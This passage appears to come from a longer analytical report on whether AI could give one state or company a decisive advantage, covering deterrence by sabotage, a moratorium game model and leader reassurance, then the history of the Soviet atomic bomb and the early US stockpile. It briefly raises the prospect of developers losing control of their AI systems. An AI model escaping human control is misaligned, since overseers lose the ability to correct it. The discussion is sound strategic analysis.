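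The second condition is harder to meet. To stop its technology from spreading, the American government would have to forbid its own companies from selling AI services and machines to most of the world. The companies would lose much of their revenue, and Chinese competitors could take their customers. Davidson thinks a government would be most likely to try this if a small group had seized control of it, or if a bloc of democracies extended today's controls on chip exports into a general policy of outgrowing authoritarian countries. Competition among American companies would make such a policy harder to maintain.

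A growing bloc might also split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25, and partners who foresee this may refuse to form the bloc. Davidson doubts that this would stop a single country, whose government can prevent its regions from breaking away, or a bloc with a strong common ideology.

An economic lead would eventually shrink when the leader reached the limits of technology and the others caught up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while the lead lasts. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the rest would stay ahead of its rivals even if their technology were equally good.

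Davidson deliberately leaves war out of his analysis, a large omission. Outgrowing the rest of the world would take years even at very high growth rates, and rivals could watch it happening. A nuclear-armed country that expected to become irrelevant could threaten force long before then. The leader could rely on growth alone only if it persuaded such countries to accept its rise or could already defeat their deterrent.

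### How large the gap must be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether anyone will get far enough ahead to dominate. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels of ability and suggest it may be more realistic that no single step is decisive, although people who expect a decisive lead often assume that one is. A country at level 30 could then dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would need to be many steps ahead, which is difficult if each step takes more resources than the last while followers can save effort by copying.

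The usual reply is that the AI research feedback loop could take the leader through many levels before the follower has finished one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen if better training methods keep making it easier to find still better ones. But they argue that such rapid progress would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage. This is a good argument against racing, but it does little to support the multipolar view, since many competing developers could lose control of their systems too.

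They also argue that rivals could steal the leader's model. They place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand the most determined attacks by the strongest states, and think that reaching level four or five would take more than a few months. Aschenbrenner largely agrees that security is weak. He wrote in 2024 that without much better security, China could steal the key methods or the model itself, but he treats this as a problem the American government can solve. AI may also help by finding and repairing flaws faster than people can.

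How much theft matters thus depends partly on whether governments act early enough. It also depends on the thief's computing power, since a stolen model does little to help a country with few chips in a research race.

### Sabotage and preventive attack

Rivals that can't catch up with the leader may still be able to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes an arrangement called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another from seeking a decisive lead. If one state tried to build superintelligence on its own, others would first sabotage the project secretly, for example by damaging its software. If that failed, they could turn to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Expecting these attacks, no state would start such a project. The plan resembles nuclear deterrence, except that states threaten each other's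 AI projects instead of their populations.

Katzke and Futerman explain why a government might take such a risk. If it believed it would soon lose its nuclear deterrent to the other side's AI, it might prefer a limited attack now to permanent insecurity later. It might use hackers or conventional weapons, hoping that the victim, also fearing nuclear war, would limit its response. They think a state could race for superintelligence without a serious danger of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or believed they could win the race themselves.

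A country close behind the leader can still hope to win, so it has less reason to attack. If the leader's advantage began to grow quickly, its rivals would lose that hope and might attack before the lead became decisive. Close competition therefore makes both a decisive lead and a preventive attack less likely, but the risk of attack may be highest when one country starts to pull ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see several weaknesses in MAIM. Attacks on data centres would delay the leader more than stop it, because better methods and chips would still reduce the amount of hardware a project needs. If the leader's defences against hackers and spies became very strong, rivals could threaten it only with missiles, and a government that misjudged what was inside a data centre could fire at the wrong one. The threat also deters only a leader who expects others to carry it out. Any other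 leader would continue until someone attacked.

Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and other researchers at the low end. Rivals may also never be sure how far ahead the leader is. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability as they can planes and missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is stronger. This uncertainty could make a government hesitate to attack, or lead it to attack over a danger that doesn't exist.

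### A moratorium out of self-interest

The leading states could also agree to stop. A common objection is that no agreement would hold, because each state would do better by continuing whatever the other did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model to show that this isn't always true.

In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing brings a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both. A safe victory is worth 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. The winner's advantage, W, ranges from 0 to 1, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W. The model also includes how far ahead one state is and how uncertain both are about what superintelligence requires.

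A simplified case shows the logic. Suppose the states are equally strong, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and a state that races against a pausing rival is certain to win. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses can expect

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × C.

This is less than 0.5 if C is greater than about 2.3, so if leaders believe catastrophe would be more than 2.3 times as bad as victory would be good, neither gains by breaking a pause. If the loser still gets something from the winner's technology, so that W is 0.7, each can expect 0.65 from a mutual pause, and the threshold for C falls to about 1.3.

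But the pause is fragile. In the same simplified case, a state that expects the other to race does better by racing too, because it faces the 15% risk either way and racing gives it a chance to win. Both states may prefer a mutual pause and still race because neither trusts the other. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of trust. When C is below the threshold, each state races whatever it expects the other to do, which they call preemption.

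The outcome also depends on how close the states are in capability. A state with a very large lead can pause and still expect to win, so it gives up little by being careful. If the lead is smaller, the follower may keep racing while the leader pauses, in the hope of overtaking it. States that are nearly equal are the most tempted to cut corners. A race is therefore harder to stop when the states are too close for any of them to dominate.

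The model cannot show how bad governments think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters by scientists and opinion polls as evidence that concern is rising. In one poll, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is proven safe. But governments don't always follow such views, and the model leaves out the problem of checking whether the other side has stopped.

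### Reassurance by the leader

A leader could try to convince its rivals that it won't use its advantage to destroy them, which would give them less reason to attack. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this and find it difficult when everyone knows that America is about to gain a decisive advantage.

Voters and other countries may punish a government that breaks a public promise. But voters might not object to a broken promise to an adversary, and other countries could do little to punish a state that had become much stronger than they were. An expensive gesture is no more reassuring, because a government that secretly planned to dominate would be even more willing to pay for one, having more to gain from being left alone until it was ready. Even if the present government is sincere, the next may not be, or the same people may change their minds once dominance is within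 reach.

The more promising methods either give the leader a material reason to keep its word or take away its ability to break it. The United States could place valuable assets with a third party and lose them if it attacked another country's sovereignty. But the assets would have to be worth more than domination, which may be impossible. The United States could also build AI models that refuse to help with such attacks. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and other countries would need proof that no secret model lacked the restriction. A model might also help invent a weapon that works without any AI.

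Reassurance is more practical when rivals are uncertain whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether America will get it and whether America would use it. A modest increase in trust may then be enough to prevent a war. It also helps if rivals expect to catch up later, because American promises then have to hold only until they do. A government that expects to stay a few months behind needs permanent guarantees much less than one that expects to fall behind forever.

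### Whether a company could dominate

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the available chips. It would then need more machines, factories and other physical capital than everyone else combined. The world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, far too much for one company to buy.

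Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a competitor catches up in AI. If robots could build more robots and factories fast enough to double that capital every month, it would reach $512 trillion by then. Davidson himself estimates that capital would double about once a year soon after AI matched human abilities. At that pace, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion. He later judged faster doubling more plausible if a burst of AI research came first, but he still considers the whole scenario unlikely.

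It also requires the government to stand aside while a private company gains enough industry to equip an army. Events in June 2026 suggest that the American government would not. That month an executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could offer them again from July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

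The episode shows that the government can use existing powers to take a leading company's best product off the market within days. It is weaker evidence that the government can control research, because stopping sales is much easier than directing thousands of specialists, and a company can gain a lead from models it uses only internally. But a company that had to hide its strongest models from its own government would find it hard to build the factories or weapons that dominance requires.

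Other countries may not distinguish sharply between American companies and the American state. Patell and Guest note that the Defense Department has awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, now SpaceXAI. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power. A rival that sees a company's lead as a national one may react as if the American government held it.

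### National projects

A state could also bring its companies together. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The programme would try to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, before anyone else does. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission gave no evidence that China was pursuing such AI to gain a decisive advantage, as Mateusz reports. If China was not doing so, an American crash programme could start a race to build it.

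Such a project could create a lead that no company has today. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 the five largest American developers together used computing power equal to 6.1 million H100 chips, about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI used alone and about 40% of the world total. Much of it serves customers, but a government could redirect some of it to research. The companies would also stop hiding discoveries from one another, so everyone in the project could use the methods for speeding up research that Anthropic now keeps from competitors.

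The number of developers is therefore a poor measure of the number of independent powers. Five American companies may become a single competitor in an emergency, and China's government could combine the work of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Governments have not gone this far. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that states were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved freely between companies and countries, and that many leading models were open-weight. They doubted that a true race between states had begun. The American government has since intervened much more, but mainly by restricting releases, chips and foreign access, and the companies still compete.

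A national project would also create risks for the country that ran it. Katzke and Futerman think its size would make it almost impossible to hide, so it could provoke attacks from rivals that might not attack a group of private companies. AI strong enough to defeat a foreign army would also be strong enough to use against domestic opponents, and a single project would let very few people control it. As long as several companies control the best models, a leader who wanted to misuse them would need the cooperation of more than one.

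## How the Soviet Union ended the American atomic monopoly

The United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all worked on an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Only the American programme, the Manhattan Project, produced one before the war ended. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, using information from spies, captured uranium and the labour of several hundred thousand workers.

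### Why only one wartime programme succeeded

When a neutron hits the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. A material that can sustain this chain reaction is called fissile, and a bomb needs several kilograms of it. Uranium-235 is fissile, but it makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous plants. Plutonium, which is also fissile, forms from uranium in a nuclear reactor, and chemists can then extract it.

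*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) rates each step towards a bomb by how long it took and how many countries failed at it. The basic idea was easy once German scientists had published the discovery of fission, the splitting of the nucleus. In early 1939 Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all realised within about a week of one another that a chain reaction might be possible, and Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published the evidence that spring.

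Political commitment was harder to get. For three years an American committee with little money made slow progress, and the whole programme spent about $15 million. In September 1942 the government made the bomb a top priority, and it spent about $1.8 billion over the next three years. At its peak the project employed 125,000 people and cost 0.4% of American GDP. About 80% of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made fissile material, and only 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

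Britain led in theoretical work in 1941, but then joined the American project. Japan had about 100 researchers and too little uranium. German physicists wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian of the Soviet bomb says that Germany had essentially decided against building a bomb, so its programme hardly counts as a full attempt.

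Scientific insight still mattered. The Americans spent two years on a type of uranium bomb that would have fizzled, until British scientists told them that a bomb needed fast neutrons. The plutonium bomb also required implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once, and Ord doubts that the Americans could have developed it in time without three particular experts. Spies could pass these ideas to the Soviet Union, but it had to build its own reactors and factories.

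### The Soviet programme from 1942 to 1949

Soviet physicists had studied chain reactions before the war, and in 1941 two of them calculated that about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. The German invasion that June stopped most of this work. In the autumn John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in the British government, passed on the conclusions of a secret British study that found a bomb feasible. The Soviet government did not act on them. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap.

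On September 28, 1942, Stalin ordered a small project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. The Americans made their own bomb a priority that month. The physicist Igor Kurchatov led the Soviet project, and in 1943 he had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Beria took charge at the end of 1944, and in May 1945 he and Kurchatov asked for just 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

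The Soviet Union expanded its bomb project after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Within weeks Stalin had set up a special committee under Beria and a directorate to manage the new plants. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. Kurchatov's first experimental reactor started up in Moscow in December 1946, and a larger one in the Urals began to produce plutonium in June 1948. On August 29, 1949 the Soviet Union exploded a copy of the American plutonium bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

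Most of the four-year lag came from starting late. The American programme took 34 months to go from top priority in September 1942 to its first test in July 1945. The Soviet crash programme began 35 months after the American one. It took 48 months, 14 months longer, even though the Soviet Union knew from the start that a bomb would work and already had much of the American design.

### Proof that a bomb would work

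Before Hiroshima, no government could be sure that a bomb was feasible. Ord compares the decision to pursue one with an auction in which even the losing bidders pay. A government could lose its money and get no weapon either because it spent too little or because a bomb was impossible, and Hiroshima ruled out the second possibility.

The proof at Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked probably helped the Soviet Union more than any single technical secret. Kurchatov had read the British study in late 1942 and reported that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. More intelligence arrived throughout the war, but Stalin started a crash programme only after Hiroshima. The bombing also showed him that a rival had a terrible weapon he lacked, and the war that had absorbed his country's resources was ending. The timing alone therefore doesn't show how much the proof influenced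 his decision, compared with fear and the end of the war.

The American government then published a technical history of its own project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, knew that thousands of scientists would soon go home and talk. He commissioned the Smyth Report, released on August 12, 1945, to set limits on what they could discuss. It covered uranium separation, reactors and plutonium production, but left out implosion.

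Ord thinks the report was of little use to the Soviets because it mainly confirmed what their spies had already told them. The one exception he gives is reactor poisoning, a build-up of waste products that absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The first edition mentioned it, but the Americans removed the sentence from the second, and Soviet readers who compared the two realised that it was important.

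The historian Michael Gordin rates the report more highly, as a checklist of problems and a primer for the thousands of engineers who joined the Soviet project. The two views are compatible, because Kurchatov had seen the intelligence but most of his engineers had not, and they could read the published report.

### Espionage

Soviet spies sent home about 10,000 pages on the bomb. The most useful early information arrived in March 1943. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium was mixed evenly with the material that slows the neutrons, and in 1940 they had concluded that such a reactor would not run on natural uranium. When they learned that the Americans and British were building reactors that ran on natural uranium, they looked at other layouts and almost immediately found one that worked, with lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice. They also learned from the same intelligence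 that a reactor would produce plutonium, which could be used in a bomb.

The best Soviet source on the bomb was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team. In October 1945 Beria received a detailed plan of the implosion bomb, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, had independently described the bomb a year earlier, so the Soviets could check one account against the other. David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied details of the explosives. Historians did not identify a fourth Los Alamos spy, the engineer Oscar Seborer, until 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019).

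Most estimates of the time this saved are between one and two years:

- In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, credited Fuchs alone with one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*.
- The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for the US Congress, put the gain from Fuchs and three others at 18 months or more.
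- The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cited estimates of about two years.
- Holloway thought that the spies had saved "months or even years", in the words of the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).
- The historian William Burr, in a collection of declassified documents, gives a year or two (Burr (2009)), and Ord also reports one to two years as the usual estimate.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody can observe how the Soviet programme would have gone without spies. The Joint Committee reasoned from the American programme, arguing that the Americans would be at least 18 months further ahead if they had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945. This assumes that missing knowledge held back both countries equally, although the Soviet Union was also short of uranium. The committee also counted Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who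 had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, among the spies, without evidence that he had passed on any secrets before then.

The historian Richard Rhodes estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union two years, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of in August 1945, when they could have read about it in the Smyth Report. But for most of that time Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, had only a small laboratory in a country at war, so he could not have used the whole head start.

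The stolen bomb design may have saved the Soviets less time than its fame suggests. Los Alamos developed implosion in about two years. The Soviets had the design by October 1945 but no plutonium for a bomb until 1949, so they might have finished a design of their own while they waited. The stolen design did spare them many experiments, some dangerous, and made their first test much less likely to fail.

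If the usual estimates are right, the American monopoly would have lasted until 1950 or 1951 without espionage. Holloway also thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb on their own, though more slowly. Their skill was one reason the intelligence was so valuable, since a country without strong physicists could not have used it.

### Uranium and labour

The United States and Britain tried to deny uranium to everyone else by buying it up. By the end of the war they controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. Holloway says the Soviet leaders did not know in August 1945 where they would get uranium.

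Captured German uranium eased the Soviet project's first uranium shortage. In May 1945 a Soviet search party that included the physicist Yulii Khariton found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, containing about 85 tons of uranium, hidden in a German town. An early graphite reactor needed around 50 tons, and Soviet mines produced less than 15 tons in 1945. Kurchatov later said that the find had saved a year. Holloway takes this to refer to the first experimental reactor. The bomb may have gained less time, since the production reactor depended on later supplies. American troops had meanwhile removed about 1,000 tons from an area due to become part of the Soviet zone.

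In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large uranium deposits in the mountains on the German side of the Czechoslovak border. Uranium production in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe rose from about 110 tons that year to almost 1,270 tons in 1949, when more than half came from Germany. Soviet miners often had to work with ore that was only 1% or 2% uranium, while the best American-controlled ore was at least 50%, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005).

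Anglo-American control of high-grade ore made the Soviet bomb more expensive and probably delayed it. If 100 tons of oxide brought the first reactor forward by a year, the shortage was severe in 1945 and 1946. But the policy assumed that usable uranium was rare, and uranium proved to be common once a government was willing to pay for low-grade ore.

Stalin's government paid mainly in labour. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people working on the project in some way:

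| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Mining in Eastern Europe, mostly East Germany | 200,000 |
| Prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union | more than 100,000 |
| Construction | more than 200,000 |
| Weapons laboratory, plutonium production and uranium enrichment | about 100,000 |

The Manhattan Project had 125,000 employees at its peak. The comparison with the Soviet project is not exact, because the Soviet count includes miners and comes from two years after the first test. About half of the people in the Soviet count were looking for uranium or mining it, which had been a minor problem for the Americans. The Soviet Union did this after losing 26 or 27 million people in the war, and it used prisoners for some of the work.

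### What the Americans expected

The best early forecasts came from outside the intelligence services. Krepon's *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* reports that after Hiroshima, most experts expected the Soviets to need four or five years. Groves and Vannevar Bush, a senior overseer of American wartime research, expected about 20. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) reports that in April 1947 Groves and Oppenheimer still believed a Soviet bomb was ten years away. The table shows how the official forecasts changed.

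| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | CIA analysts | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| April 1947 | US Naval Intelligence | 1952 at the earliest |
| December 1947 | CIA analysts | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | CIA analysts | Most likely mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| July 1949 | Joint committee of US agencies | Most likely mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

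Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee came closer, expecting a bomb by January 1951. The American forecasts became more precise over the years but less accurate. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the agency's director told President Truman that a bomb by mid-1950 was only "remotely possible". CIA analysts repeated the estimate on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet test, and again on September 20, when debris from the explosion was already in American laboratories.

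The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet uranium supply. They trusted prewar geological surveys, which showed very little ore in Soviet territory, over newer evidence. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. American factories made three to five tons a year. Calcium this pure was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and no other use would have required so much. Shipping papers showed that some went to a Soviet uranium plant. The analysts calculated that the calcium was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month, but dismissed the result because they believed the Soviets could not have that much ore.

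The analysts also used the American project as a timetable. In June 1947 they assumed the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, which the Americans had achieved in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 more months to test a bomb, so the analysts put the earliest Soviet test at January 1950. Steury considers this method misleading because it ignored espionage, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb would work. Yet the 31-month interval was nearly right. Kurchatov's reactor had started in December 1946, and the Soviet test came 32 months later. The analysts were off by about half a year on the reactor and by much more afterwards, when they assumed that a lack of ore and equipment would slow the Soviets down.

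Better intelligence did not correct the error. The State Department (1949) described the July estimate as the first to rest on reliable evidence instead of educated guesses. That evidence showed a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which can replace graphite in a reactor. The department reasoned that if the Soviets used only heavy water, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. American intelligence had not heard even rumours of Soviet graphite pure enough for a reactor. But according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the only Soviet reactor for producing plutonium in 1949 used graphite. The July estimate also predicted that the mines in Saxony would run out within about a year, but German uranium production rose by more than half in 1950.

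Secrecy on both sides made the forecasts worse. Soviet scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear physics, and Soviet nuclear plants were deep inside the country. The Americans also did not know how much they had lost to spies, since British police did not arrest Fuchs until early 1950. The CIA gave the question little attention, and none of the roughly 80 estimates its analysis office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

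### How the Americans found out

The Soviet government kept the test secret because it did not want to give the United States a reason to build more bombs. The Americans discovered it within days. According to Burr, a US Air Force weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska on September 3, 1949, with filters for catching radioactive dust, and technicians found radioactivity on them after it landed. The detection system had already raised 111 alarms, all with natural causes such as earthquakes.

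This time more planes collected samples, including British ones north of Scotland, and the US Navy found traces in rainwater. On September 9 the CIA's director told Truman that the first hypothesis was an explosion in Asia, according to Burr (2019). Chemists established that the material came from a plutonium bomb and was less than about a month old, and weather records helped date the explosion to between August 27 and 29. Truman announced the test on September 23.

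The Americans were lucky to have a detection system running in time for the Soviet test. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, started pressing for one in April 1947, when most officials thought a Soviet bomb was many years away, but routine flights did not begin until the spring of 1949. If the test had come a year earlier, the United States might not have known for some time that it had lost its monopoly.

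The CIA's director later told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". That was true of the earliest date the agency had thought possible, but the date it had called most likely was almost four years after the Soviet test.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test prompted the United States to begin a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. This bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light nuclei, and it can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945. In the most effective design, radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel. The Americans first tested this two-stage design on November 1, 1952, with a device far too large to use as a weapon.

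How long the American lead lasted depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. On August 12, 1953, nine months after the American test, the Soviet Union tested a bomb with layers of fusion fuel. It was small enough to be a usable weapon, but Ord notes that most of its energy came from fission, and the American device had been more than 20 times as powerful. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb on November 22, 1955. Burr's *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* describes how American analysts later identified that explosion as a two-stage test.

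For weapons of the same design, the second lead lasted three years, compared with a little over four for the first atomic bomb. The difference is smaller than one might expect, given that by 1950 the Soviet Union had working reactors, enough uranium and an experienced weapons laboratory. Its physicists had also been studying fusion since at least 1948, without waiting for the Americans to show that the effort was worthwhile.

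The Soviets may have had less help from spies with the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs had told them about an early American design that later proved unworkable, and Soviet researchers kept working on their own version of it until the end of 1953. Historians do not know whether Soviet intelligence obtained the two-stage design that worked. Soviet scientists switched to that design in early 1954 and tested a bomb less than two years later. As with the atomic bomb, much of the lag came before they committed to a method that worked.

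## What the United States could and could not do with its atomic monopoly

For four years no other country could answer an atomic attack with atomic bombs of its own. In that time the United States never attacked the Soviet Union and won few concessions from it, partly because the American stockpile held far fewer usable bombs than most people assumed. Even President Truman did not learn the true state of the stockpile until 1947.

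### The number of bombs

The Americans stored their early atomic bombs as separate parts. The scarcest part was the nuclear core of plutonium or enriched uranium. The rest of the bomb, called the assembly, included the conventional explosives, the casing and the electrical systems.

The table shows the official totals from the US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), next to a higher series that also appears in reference works. A megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT.

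| Year | Official stockpile | Explosive power (megatons) | Higher series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

The official totals seem to describe the middle of each year. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a dissertation chapter on the American weapons programme, repeats the separate counts of cores and assemblies that the historian David Alan Rosenberg published in 1982. He counted nine of each in mid-1946, 13 cores and 29 assemblies a year later, and 50 cores and 53 assemblies in 1948. The official totals match his counts of cores. Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010) also plots the totals by fiscal year, which then ended on June 30. The 1945 figure must be from later in the year, since the first test was in July.

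Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives the higher series, and the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from NRDC, an American environmental group, labels the same series as year-end figures. The series probably contains no new information, because each number is the average of two neighbouring official totals, rounded up where necessary. The 110 for 1948, for example, is halfway between the official totals of 50 and 170.

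The historian Richard Rhodes instead counts 50 cores by the end of 1947. That fits the official total for mid-1948 only if the stockpile hardly grew in the first half of that year. On either count, the United States had about 50 bombs when the Berlin blockade began in June 1948. It had 170 or somewhat more when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Production was slow at first because most of the wartime scientists had gone home and the reactors at Hanford were deteriorating. In January 1947 David Lilienthal, who led the new Atomic Energy Commission, visited Los Alamos and left thinking that only one or two bombs would work. When Truman heard the true figures later that year, he "looked grim and gray", according to a witness quoted in *The Sandia Pioneers* (Abrahamson, 2002). The shortage eased after tests in April and May 1948 proved designs that got more explosive power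 from less material.

### Assembling and delivering them

The main American weapon after the war was the Fat Man, the plutonium bomb used on Nagasaki. It weighed more than 10,000 pounds, and crews could not keep one ready for long. Its batteries took 24 hours to charge, and after three days the crew had to remove the outer case to recharge them. The plutonium core gave off enough heat to soften the surrounding explosives within hours, so the crew had to insert it at the last stage. The small neutron source at the centre lost half its strength about every four months.

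Scientists had assembled the bombs during the war. In August 1946 Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, warned General Groves that the country had no organisation able to assemble one at short notice. In an emergency, he wrote, it would take less time to make the parts than to gather and train a crew. The Army activated a special battalion at Sandia Base in New Mexico that month. According to Abrahamson, its officers cut the time needed to assemble one bomb from days to hours.

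In November 1947 the armed forces flew the parts of six bombs to Utah by a roundabout route that imitated a journey to an overseas base, and assembled the bombs there. A bomber dropped one over California without its core, and the explosives went off at the right height. Until then, more than two years after Hiroshima, the armed forces had not shown that they could assemble and drop an atomic bomb without the scientists.

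Even when the stockpile reached 50 bombs, assembling 20 of them would have taken about a month, according to *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*.

Aircraft were scarce too, because only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry the bomb. The United States had 46 of them at the end of the war and 23 in working order at the end of 1946. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) gives 22 for 1947. By the time there were 50 bombs, about 35 aircraft were available but only 20 crews were trained. An attack in mid-1948 therefore probably could not have used more than about 20 bombs in its first month.

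The B-29 could not fly from the United States to Soviet targets and back. It needed bases in places such as Britain or Egypt, or crews willing to fly one-way missions, which an American officer proposed in a military journal in 1947. The B-36 could attack from North America, but it began to arrive only in 1948 and was not fully in service until 1951.

### What the war plans required

American planners first worked out how many bombs they wanted in September 1945, within weeks of Japan's surrender. Major General Lauris Norstad of the Army Air Forces sent Groves an estimate of what it would take to destroy the Soviet Union's capacity to wage war:

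| Purpose | Minimum | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet cities (15 or 66) | 39 | 204 |
| Possible enemy bases in the Western Hemisphere | 10 | 10 |
| Cutting off the battlefield | 10 | 10 |
| Bombs that must reach their targets | 59 | 224 |
| Bombs needed if 48% are effective | 123 | 466 |

At the time, the United States had enough material for one or two bombs. The stockpile did not pass the minimum until sometime between mid-1948 and mid-1949, and did not pass the optimum until after mid-1951.

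Groves thought the numbers excessive. He argued that a bomb could end a city's usefulness without destroying all of it, as Hiroshima had shown. With one bomb per city instead of about three, the minimum falls to 73, which was still more than the United States had in mid-1948. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, considers such requirements arbitrary throughout the Cold War. The 1945 estimate depends heavily on guesses, but nine or 13 bombs would have been too few under any reasonable guess.

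The war plans that followed had the same problem. The planners who drafted Pincher in 1946 assumed a long war like the Second World War. Bombers would attack Soviet industry from overseas bases and the Navy would blockade Soviet ports, while the United States mobilised for a possible invasion. Broiler, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved in November 1947, called for 34 atomic bombs on 24 cities, seven of them on Moscow, according to Battle. Broiler's planners assumed that at least 100 bombs would be available, about twice as many as existed the following June. The Atomic Energy Commission had told them almost nothing about the stockpile until late 1947.

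The crews might also have failed to find their targets, because their information was old and often wrong. Battle reports that the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949.

Meanwhile the Soviet army could have struck back in Europe. American planners thought it could reach the Rhine within a day and soon occupy nearly the whole continent except Britain and Scandinavia. Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, says American policymakers overestimated the size of the Soviet forces. But the planners' own estimate influenced how much they expected to lose in a war.

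### The Harmon report

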